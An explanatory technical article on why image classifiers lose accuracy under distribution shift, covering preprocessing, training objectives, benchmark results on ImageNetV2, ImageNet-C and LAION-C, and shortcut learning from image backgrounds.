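# Why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs, and how sampling, feature processing, model choice and hyperparameters make them fragile

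## The image classification pipeline and what a test score promises

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Photo libraries, factory inspection lines and driver-assistance systems use them. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training procedure sets these numbers using labelled examples. Developers usually summarize a finished classifier by its accuracy, the share of held-out test images it labels correctly. This estimate applies to images from one source, prepared in one way, and may not hold if either the source or the preparation changes.

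### From a photograph to a label

In the first stage, developers choose a source of training images, such as a web search, a hospital archive or the camera on a test car, and people or software label each image. Statisticians treat the labeled images as a sample from a probability distribution $P(x, y)$, called the training distribution, where each draw yields an image $x$ and its label $y$. Nobody can write this distribution down, so developers have only the sample to work with.

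*Models and pre-trained weights*, a documentation page for the widely used software library PyTorch, includes a short program that classifies a portrait photograph of the computer scientist Grace Hopper. The photograph is 517 pixels wide and 606 high. The program uses ResNet-50, a network with 25.6 million parameters that was trained on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

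The portrait starts as a compressed JPEG file. A decoder expands the file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, about 940,000 numbers in all. The grid is the wrong size for the network. According to *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), most models expect one fixed input size, such as 224 by 224 pixels for VGG19 or 299 by 299 for InceptionV3. Pictures are usually larger, so they have to be downscaled first.

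PyTorch's *resnet50* lists the exact preprocessing steps for ResNet-50. With the default weights, the software shrinks the picture until its shorter side measures 232 pixels, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of neighbouring old ones (bilinear interpolation). It keeps the central square of 224 by 224 pixels. Then it divides every value by 255 and normalises it by subtracting a fixed mean for its colour and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. For red these constants are 0.485 and 0.229, so a red value of 200 becomes 0.784 and then 1.31.

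These sizes are conventions, and they differ even between two sets of weights for the same network. The older ResNet-50 weights use a resize to 256 pixels before the same crop. On the Hopper portrait, the newer procedure keeps about 80% of the picture's area and the older one about 65%. According to PyTorch, there is no standard way to preprocess images, and the wrong preprocessing may lower accuracy or produce incorrect outputs. We write $g$ for the whole preparation, from decoding to normalisation.

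The network, $f$, receives a block of 150,528 numbers. Its layers turn the block into a much shorter list, and the last layer computes from that list one raw score for each class, the logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so the softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

Here $o_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces the formula with the classes cat, chicken and dog. Suppose a picture yields logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 2.72, which sum to 11.76. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23. The decision step picks the class with the largest value, which is cat, with a confidence of 0.63. Some applications add a threshold and send any picture whose confidence falls below it to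 a person.

Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes which class has the highest score. The confidence depends on how far apart the logits are. Doubling all three logits, for example, keeps cat as the top class but raises its confidence to 0.84. This confidence need not equal the probability that the prediction is correct.

The probabilities also have to sum to 1 over the listed classes, whatever the picture shows. The cat-chicken-dog classifier will therefore divide the whole probability among three animals even when the picture shows a bicycle, and it sometimes assigns one of them high confidence. Hopper's portrait is a mild case of the same problem, since ImageNet has no category for her. The program prints whichever of its 1,000 categories scores highest, and its percentage.

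### What training minimises

Training needs a loss function, a formula that grades each answer. For classifiers the usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the picture in the example shows a cat, the loss is $-\ln 0.63 = 0.46$. If it shows a dog, the loss is $-\ln 0.23 = 1.47$. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training images small:

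$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Developers want a low expected loss over the whole distribution $P$. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that they cannot compute this loss because they do not know $P$, so they minimise the average loss over the sample instead. This is called empirical risk minimisation.

The search proceeds in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a handful of images, works out how the loss would change with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. For each logit, the slope of the loss is the predicted probability minus the true value, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With a cat in the picture, the slopes are −0.37, 0.14 and 0.23, so a step that reduces the loss raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. The loss would reach zero only if the gap between the logits were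 infinite, so training keeps pushing them apart even after the answer is right.

The training loss is an average over images, so a group that makes up 1% of the training images makes up 1% of the terms in the sum. The loss also doesn't account for why a cue predicts the label, so a background that happens to appear with cats in the training images lowers it just as well as the shape of a cat.

Before training starts, developers choose a model family, the set of functions that training searches. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls this the hypothesis set. Examples include ResNets, which slide small filters across the image, and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute relations between them. Developers also choose hyperparameters, settings that training does not learn from the data, such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step,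 and the number of epochs, or full passes through the training images.

Most developers also use data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for instance by mirroring them or cropping them differently on each pass. MixUp blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image covers. Augmentation widens the training distribution, but only in ways the developer thought of. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses "training recipe" for the combination of augmentation, loss, schedule and regularisation (techniques that discourage the model from fitting the training images too closely).

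The random seed, the starting number for the software's random-number generator, comes last. It fixes the initial parameters, the order of the images and the random alterations. The seed matters because many different parameter settings give highly accurate predictions, and changing the seed will usually lead training to a different one.

### What a held-out score estimates

Accuracy on the training images is a poor guide to accuracy on new images, because training fits the parameters to those images. A flexible enough network can fit random labels perfectly and then do no better than guessing on new images. Developers therefore set some images aside and test the finished classifier on them. Since the classifier doesn't depend on these images, its error rate on them is an ordinary sample average, like a poll result.

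A test score is more precise when the test set is larger. With $n$ test images, the standard deviation of the measured error is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, 2,500 images therefore give a margin of one percentage point at one standard deviation, and about 10,000 give the same margin at two. Halving the margin requires four times as many images.

This holds only for a single classifier tested once. If a developer tries twenty models on the same test images and reports the best, its score is probably partly luck. If the developer looks at the last score before designing the next model, information from the test set leaks into the design. The usual remedy is to split the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing hyperparameters, and a test set that isn't used until the end.

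Even a spotless test has a limited subject. Suppose the images met in use come from a distribution $Q$, and the product prepares them with a procedure $h$. The test estimates the first of these quantities, and users experience the second:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(g(x)) \neq y\big] \qquad\qquad \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[f(h(x)) \neq y\big]$$

The two agree for any classifier if $Q = P$ and $h = g$. The first equality, together with independent draws, is what statisticians call the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption. The second equality gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like an implementation detail. A phone app that replaces one resizing routine with another violates it, even though the network is unchanged.

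Independence fails easily too. Ten frames from one video count as ten test images but carry little more information than one frame. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* notes in a footnote that samples are typically not independent in practice.

The test set also cannot show that $Q$ differs from $P$. Developers commonly make it by splitting off a random part of the collection that supplied the training images, so it shares that collection's peculiarities. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) points out that the error bound requires a test sample from the true target distribution, which is an assumption about how people collected the data that the mathematics cannot guarantee.

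### Kinds of distribution shift

Any difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift. The useful distinctions concern which part of the distribution moves.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images differs between the training source $P$ and the new source $Q$ ($Q(x) \neq P(x)$), but the correct label for any given image stays the same ($Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$). *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat should still be labeled a cat, but the network was never trained on cartoons. Statisticians can sometimes correct for covariate shift by giving each training image the weight $Q(x)/P(x)$, so that images typical of the new source count for more. This works only if the training source could have produced every kind of image met in use. If $P$ includes no cartoons, the weight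 for a cartoon is infinite, and the training set has no cartoons to apply it to.

Label shift changes the class frequencies, $P(y)$, while the images within each class look as they did before. For example, a developer might train a classifier on 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, then deploy it where some categories appear daily and others almost never. Overall accuracy can then change even though accuracy within each class stays the same. A classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 60% of chickens scores 77.5% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 63.5% on a farm camera where 90% of the animals are chickens and the rest are cats.

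The mix can also change inside the classes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this sub-population shift as a move from $\sum_i \alpha_i P_i(x,y)$ to $\sum_i \beta_i P_i(x,y)$, where the groups $P_i$ stay the same but their proportions change. For example, 90% of the patients in a collection of skin-lesion photographs might have light skin, while 90% of the patients at a clinic have dark skin. If the classifier is weak on dark skin, that weakness affects only a tenth of the test cases but nine tenths of the clinic's patients. Each photograph may look ordinary on its own, so a check for unusual inputs could miss the shift.

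An image can also belong to a class that the training data never contained, as when a fox walks past the cat-chicken-dog camera. Krumpl and colleagues define this case by disjoint label sets, meaning that none of the new images' true labels is on the classifier's list. Every label the classifier can give is wrong, so the best outcome is that it refuses to answer. The fox violates what Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-set assumption, the belief that test inputs follow the training distribution. Both the fox and the cartoon are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which the training distribution would produce rarely or never.

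Researchers do not agree on the names for these shifts. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves "semantic shift" for novel classes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as any change in the label distribution, which also covers the farm camera. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates label shift with an added class. It is safest to check a paper's formula before relying on the name. Using "label shift" for old classes in new proportions and "semantic shift" for new classes avoids most of the confusion.

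Another kind of shift, concept shift, changes what the labels mean but not the images. If people swapped the words "cat" and "dog", a previously perfect cat-dog classifier would get every answer wrong, and inspecting the images alone could not reveal the change.

### Bad luck and attack

In all these cases, nobody chose the input to make the classifier fail, as an attacker would. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates the two situations and excludes failures that arise without an adversary from its catalogue of attacks. The same flaw may underlie both, but how often it matters depends on whether there is an attacker.

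A classifier that makes no mistake on 10,000 test images may still, at 95% confidence, fail on about 3 images in 10,000 from the same source. For an ordinary user that is negligible. An attacker who finds one of those failures can submit it every time, and can also manufacture inputs that the source would never have produced. The relevant quantity is then no longer the average error but the chance that some permitted alteration works:

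$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\text{there is a } \delta \in \Delta \text{ with } f(g(x+\delta)) \neq y\big]$$

$\Delta$ is the set of alterations the attacker may make, such as changes too small for a person to notice. An image altered in this way is an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack within a stated $\Delta$. Since no practical attack tries every alteration, the measured figure can overstate how well the classifier withstands the alterations in $\Delta$.

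How well an attacker can search $\Delta$ depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, parameters, training data and hyperparameters, and can directly compute which pixel changes raise the loss. Few real attackers have such access, but according to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

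A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the classifier's internals, but can often send it images and read its outputs. Attacks that do this are called query attacks, and they are easier when the outputs include confidence scores than when they contain only the predicted label. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which involves training a separate model, called the surrogate, using full knowledge of it to craft adversarial examples, and trying them on the target. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the target, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

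Some attackers don't need to know anything about the network. An image-scaling attack alters a large picture so that resizing turns it into a different picture, which the network may then classify correctly. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), the attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the target size, and in some settings only the target size.

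## How much accuracy classifiers lose on new kinds of images

To measure how much accuracy falls on images from outside the training source, researchers have built test sets that keep ImageNet's categories but use different pictures. The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of a classifier's accuracy, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers chose or altered the pictures.

### Four ways to build a harder test

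The mildest change is a new set of the same kind of pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to create ImageNet's test images. They collected pictures from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's creators had used, and paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to check them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidates for one category and selected the pictures that showed it. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten per category.

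Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new test images. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because 10,000 images give a 95% margin of about one point. Newer models lost slightly less than older ones, which suggests that overfitting to the old test images was not the cause. Developers had tuned their models on those images for years, so overfitting should have hurt the newest, most tuned models most. An equal penalty for every model remains possible, but Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder.

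An experiment with the workers' votes supports this. The selection frequency of an image is the share of workers who selected it for its category. From the same pool of candidates, Recht and colleagues drew three test sets:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original test images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
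| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-selected images per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. This gap is about as large as the full range of accuracy among the convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet (the oldest) and its close equivalents.

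The matching rule relies on a noisy measurement, because only ten or so workers judged each candidate. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) argues that this noise can bias the new set. Suppose the average Flickr candidate fits its category less well than the average ImageNet picture. A candidate that nine out of ten workers select is then more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same vote count to be a poor fit that scored high by chance. The new set will therefore be harder than the original even though the vote counts match. The classifiers did lose 11.8 points on the new pictures, but some of that loss may come from the replication procedure, in which case a perfect replication would have found a smaller one.

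*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to test classifiers on everyday image damage rather than the worst case an attacker could find. According to *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019), software applies 15 types of corruption to each ImageNet validation image at five severities. The 50,000 validation images therefore yield 3.75 million test images. Each has an undamaged original, so any drop in accuracy comes from the damage, not from a change in subject matter.

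The usual score compares a network with AlexNet. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier paper on the benchmark, defines the corruption error for a corruption $c$ as

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images the network gets wrong at severity $s$. A relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images. The two can disagree. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 44% of clean images and, averaged over the severities, 80% of blurred ones, while a newer network misclassifies 24% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80 = 0.75, which looks like progress. But both networks lose 36 points to blur, so the relative score is 1.

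Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) found much the same with real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet, networks became more accurate in general, but their relative robustness to corruption hardly changed. The paper also specifies that networks should not be trained on the benchmark's 75 test corruptions. That condition becomes important when networks are trained on web-scale data.

Averages over severities also mix mildly damaged pictures with ones that hardly anyone could recognise. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise visibly reduces the accuracy of CLIP, a model discussed below, from severity 3, and that shot noise, another kind of random speckle, does so from severity 4. It omits severity 5 because the damage often hides the object.

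ObjectNet shows everyday objects at unusual angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. A classifier that relies on seeing chairs upright beside tables will do badly on it, so researchers can use it to check for the background shortcuts described in the next section.

ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because models fail on them. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes its pictures as ImageNet objects in scenes weird enough to fool most models. This selection makes scores hard to interpret. If a developer collects every picture that a 95% accurate classifier gets wrong, that classifier will score 0% on the collection. A second classifier, also 95% accurate but with unrelated mistakes, would score about 95%. A low score on such a set shows that a model makes many of the same mistakes as the models used to select the pictures,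 but it does not estimate how often the model will fail in any particular setting.

### Accuracy on the line

If one plots every classifier as a point, with its accuracy on familiar images on one axis and its accuracy on shifted images on the other, the points often fall close to a straight line. Researchers call this accuracy on the line. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted, in percentage points,

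$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

The models ranked in almost the same order on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, so a developer who picked a model by its ordinary ImageNet score would also have picked a good one for ImageNetV2.

The trend line also helps compare models more fairly, since a classifier may do well on shifted images merely because it does well on all images. Effective robustness corrects for this by measuring how far a model lies above the line. As Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Models Out Of Line*, an effectively robust model is more accurate on shifted images than its accuracy on familiar images would predict.

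ResNet-152 scores 78.3% on the original test images and 67.0% on the new ones, a loss of 11.3 points. The line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7% on the new images, so the model's effective robustness is 0.3 points, well inside the margin of error. Its loss is about what one would expect of any classifier with the same accuracy on the original images.

The formula above can misjudge effective robustness at low accuracies, where the relation between accuracy on old and new images curves. This probably happened with Fisher vectors, an image-recognition method older than the convolutional networks in the study. Recht and colleagues found that Fisher vectors scored 35.1% on the old images and 24.1% on the new. The formula predicts 18.8% on the new images, so the method appears to have 5.3 points of effective robustness, far more than any modern network in the comparison.

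A line fits the accuracies better on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy $\alpha$ with $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each point of accuracy is harder to gain. On this scale, a line through only ResNet-152 and AlexNet predicts about 25% accuracy for Fisher vectors, and their advantage disappears.

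Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, and they caution that it need not be the true explanation. Give each image a difficulty $\tau$ and each classifier $j$ a skill $s_j$, and let the probability of a correct answer be $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy on that set satisfies

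$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_j) = \frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}$$

This is a linear function of skill. Two test sets with different $\mu$ and $\sigma$ give two linear functions of the same $s_j$, so the accuracies on the two sets also lie on a line when plotted against each other. A test set with harder images moves the line down but doesn't change the order of the classifiers.

The model assumes that a single number describes a classifier's skill. If some images require a second skill, and classifiers with more of the first have less of the second, the line should bend or even reverse.

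### Where the relation fails

Different kinds of image damage seem to require different skills. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues sorted shifts by spatial frequency, which describes how quickly brightness and colour vary across a picture. Changes in brightness or contrast are mostly low-frequency because they affect large areas smoothly, while noise is high-frequency because it changes neighbouring pixels independently. They tested networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Accuracy on familiar images often predicted accuracy under shift, but not for pixelation or two kinds of noise.

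These networks had been pruned, meaning that between 50% and 95% of their weights were removed. Pruning can help or harm, depending on the architecture and the pruning method. Methods that look for a good subnetwork inside the untrained network made classifiers more robust to high-frequency damage such as noise. But with these methods, the correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on noisy ones could become negative, so that pruned networks that did better on ordinary images tended to do worse on noisy ones. The study also measured several other properties of the networks, but no single property, including ordinary accuracy, was consistently the best predictor of robustness.

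A classifier that is more accurate on familiar images can also be more accurate on a shifted test set overall, yet less accurate on part of it. Suppose classifier A scores 80% on familiar images and classifier B scores 90%. On four fifths of the shifted images, A scores 60% and B scores 75%. On the remaining fifth, A scores 50% and B scores 35%. Across all the shifted images, A averages 58% and B averages 67%, and these averages don't show that B is less accurate on a fifth of the images.

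Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups systematically. They trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each one classified correctly. Their procedure, OODSelect, searches for a subset of the shifted images, of a given size, on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy on familiar images.

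In one dataset of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras, one camera location is set aside for testing. Across models, accuracy on familiar images has a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on all the test pictures from that location, but −0.77 with accuracy on a selected 1,000 of them (about 16%). The selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rest look more like the training images, with bobcats centred in daylight. In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation is 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For most of those X-rays, then, the model with the best accuracy on familiar images tends to be the wrong choice.

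A search through thousands of images might find such a subset by luck. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by selecting the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero for the images misclassified most often, so general difficulty or wrong labels cannot explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two groups of models had different architectures.

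These subsets vary greatly in size. In PACS, where networks train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and are then tested on sketches, the largest subset with a clear reversal had 250 of 3,929 images. The experiments did not include ImageNetV2 or the other ImageNet tests, so it is unknown whether the averages on those tests hide similar subsets.

Methods that predict accuracy on unlabelled images do not solve this problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on datasets whose subgroups carry a strong spurious correlation, which is a link between a cue and a label that does not hold in general. The same kind of method worked on subgroups without such a link. A developer who suspects a reversal therefore needs labelled examples from the relevant subgroups.

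### Design choices that go with smaller losses

The largest set of controlled comparisons comes from Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* They trained 64 networks, or backbones, most of them on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and then froze the parameters. For each layer they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the layer's outputs as input. The 8,604 probes covered the original dataset and new ones, such as collections of flowers, birds and aircraft.

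The probes in this experiment learn new labels from new training images, so their accuracy shows whether the backbone's features are useful for other tasks. Unlike ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, the experiment does not measure how much accuracy the original classifier would lose on its old labels.

In many of the networks, probe accuracy on the new datasets rose through the early layers and fell in the later ones. Harun and colleagues call these later layers a tunnel, in which the network compresses its features until they are useful for little besides the training classes. Their main measure is the percentage of performance retained, $r = 100 \times a_p / a_m$, where $a_m$ is the probe accuracy at the best layer and $a_p$ is the accuracy at the last layer before the output. If probe accuracy peaks at 60% in the middle of the network and falls to 45% by the end, the network retains 75%.

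These are the averages from their paired comparisons:

| Change to the network | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random cropping and mirroring in training | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Increase a VGG-style network from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| Shrink the feature grid early, with 32-pixel images | 84.4% | 64.9% |
| Replace an 11-layer VGG-style network with ResNet-34 | 87.2% | 62.8% |

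The augmentation row is the cleanest comparison because its 256 pairs differ only in augmentation. Harun and colleagues meant the last row to test the number of parameters per training image, but ResNet-34 also differs from the smaller network in depth and structure, so the drop could have several causes.

Variety in the training data mattered more than volume. Spreading a fixed total of 10,000 training images over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel. Going from 100 to 700 images per class, with the number of classes fixed, had a relatively small effect. Training on 224-pixel images instead of 32-pixel ones raised the retained share a little, but had a large effect on a second measure, the product of accuracy on the old and new datasets after subtracting chance accuracy from each.

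Harun and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the retained share from eight design variables. The number of classes was the strongest predictor, followed by augmentation, and the choice between convolutional networks and vision transformers was the weakest. This ranking is only correlational, and a different mix of networks could change the order. The statistical model accounts for 62% of the variation. The tunnel may also result largely from small training sets, since most of the eight standard networks they tested with full ImageNet training had no tunnel.

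Accuracy on familiar images can be a poor guide to transfer. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks with different hyperparameters and found almost the same accuracy on familiar images but markedly different results on new classes. They also compared 20 architectures for which PyTorch offers two sets of weights, the newer of which always has higher ImageNet accuracy. The older weights transferred better for architectures in which they spread each class over more dimensions and scored higher on a related measure of how useful that spread is. This finding is also correlational, because the researchers did not change the geometry directly to test its effect on transfer.

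When images are damaged but their labels stay the same, augmentation works best if it resembles the damage. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues list augmentation that imitates the expected test images among the known ways to rise above the line. According to Li and colleagues, earlier research found that some augmentations proposed for general robustness had worked well on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions. A developer who knows that a camera will produce motion blur can add similar blur to the training images, but a good ImageNet-C score obtained this way is little evidence that a classifier will handle damage nobody foresaw.

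### Large pretraining and the problem of familiar test images

Some of the clearest cases of effective robustness come from CLIP, a family of models trained on a very large collection of web images and their captions. CLIP can classify images zero-shot, which means it compares each image with the names of the classes and needs no training on labelled examples of the task. These results suggest that enough varied data prevents the loss of accuracy on new kinds of images, but one objection is that a web-scale collection already contains pictures like those in the tests. If so, a high score may reflect familiarity with such pictures rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

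Li and colleagues checked whether LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, contains the kinds of corruption used in ImageNet-C. They searched for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found noisy, blurred and pixelated pictures. Many models trained on web images therefore break the old rule against training on the test corruptions, even if their developers never intended to.

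LAION-C, a replacement for ImageNet-C, uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with small patches cut from other images. The dataset has about 131,000 test images in 16 broad categories. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it, so the new distortions appear to be less familiar.

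A large vision transformer, pretrained on two billion LAION images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, scores 99.8% on undistorted pictures in LAION-C's 16 categories but averages 57.3% on the benchmark's distorted ones. Its accuracy on mosaics falls from 89.0% at the mildest level to 14.7% at the strongest, compared with about 6% for guessing. The average loss depends partly on the benchmark's design, because Li and colleagues set the strongest level so that either people or a mid-sized transformer would do no better than chance.

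Comparisons on the same images are therefore more informative. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9% accuracy, and the best model, a large transformer called EVA-G, reached 67.5%. Nineteen people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, averaged 47.0%, and the best scored 55.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. The models were probably not trained on these distortions, so earlier exposure cannot explain all of the progress since ResNet-50.

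The best models beat people on patched pictures. EVA-G averaged 53.4% across all levels of patching, against 35.7% for the best person. At the highest level, the patches hide over 90% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that the models identify the object from the background that remains visible, which would fail for an object in an unusual place.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the LAION-pretrained transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied. Its average accuracy on distorted images rose from 57.3% to about 88%, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Since seeing a distortion in training can add about 30 points, a web-trained model's ImageNet-C score cannot show how well it would handle a distortion missing from its training data.

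When Salaudeen and colleagues tested zero-shot vision-language models on the hidden subgroups of images they had selected, the reversal disappeared, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. They did not count this as robustness, because the datasets are public and the models may have trained on them.

Pretraining on a larger collection of images doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. The LAION-C comparison includes two mid-sized vision transformers with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy. The one pretrained on LAION scores 85.4% on ImageNet and 36.4% on LAION-C. The other, pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21K, scores 85.5% and 47.1%. The LAION-pretrained model also cuts images into coarser patches, which may explain part of the gap.

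## How the sampling of training images creates shortcuts and weak groups

Some of the weak groups that an average score doesn't show come from how developers collect training images. If nearly every training image of a cow shows grass, a network can lower its loss by detecting grass. Grass is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

### Why training favours the background

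Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pictures of cows and 1,000 of camels, where 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. The animal's shape is readable in 90% of the pictures, whatever the background. A classifier could use the background, labeling grass pictures "cow" and sand pictures "camel". It could also use the animal's shape, in which case we count every picture with an unreadable shape as an error.

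| Group | Images | Background rule correct | Shape rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Camel on sand | 950 | 950 | 855 |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,800 (90%) |

Training minimises the average loss over all 2,000 images, so it favours the background rule, which gets every cow on sand wrong. The rule also scores about 95% on a test set split off at random from the same collection, because the groups appear there in the same proportions. If the four groups counted equally, the background rule would score 50%, no better than guessing, and the shape rule would still score 90%.

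A network could also combine the two rules, using shape where it is readable and the background elsewhere. That would give 99.5% accuracy on average and 90% on the unusual groups, a better average than either rule alone. So the average loss can't fully explain why networks rely on backgrounds. Something must also prevent training from finding the better combination.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, offer an explanation for linear probes, the simple classifiers that take a network's features as input. When a probe can separate the training classes perfectly, gradient descent leads towards the separating rule with the smallest squared weights. Say the background feature takes the values −5 and 5 and the shape feature takes −1 and 1. To move the score by 1, the background needs a weight of 0.2 and the shape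 needs a weight of 1. Squared, these cost 0.04 and 1, so the background is 25 times cheaper. In general, the quantity that training keeps small is

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features along direction $k$ and $v_k$ measures how strongly the probe uses that direction. Features that vary a lot are cheap to use.

Holstege and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial examples in which a large-scale misleading cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, and added many features of pure noise. With enough noise features, the probe classified most examples by the cue and used the noise to memorise the exceptions, where the cue was wrong. This memorisation does not help it classify new exceptions.

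Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the features and removes the correlations between them so that every direction has the same variance. In the artificial data, the whitened probe was almost perfect even on its worst group, as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. When there were more, it still did much better than the ordinary probe. Whitening requires no knowledge of the shortcut, and Holstege and colleagues report gains on standard benchmarks too. But the formula also implies that if the shortcut is a faint feature, such as a slight scanner artefact, whitening makes it easier for the probe to use.

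### Backgrounds in photographs

The same problem occurs with photographs of real cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial image-tagging service tagged a cow in a pasture with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the service's top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For another beach photograph, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

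To measure this properly, they used camera traps, automatic cameras that photograph passing animals from a fixed spot. Their dataset has 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest. A network trained on pictures from ten places misclassified 19.06% of the animal pictures taken there on other days, and 41.04% of those from nine new places. The mix of species was similar, so label shift probably doesn't explain the difference.

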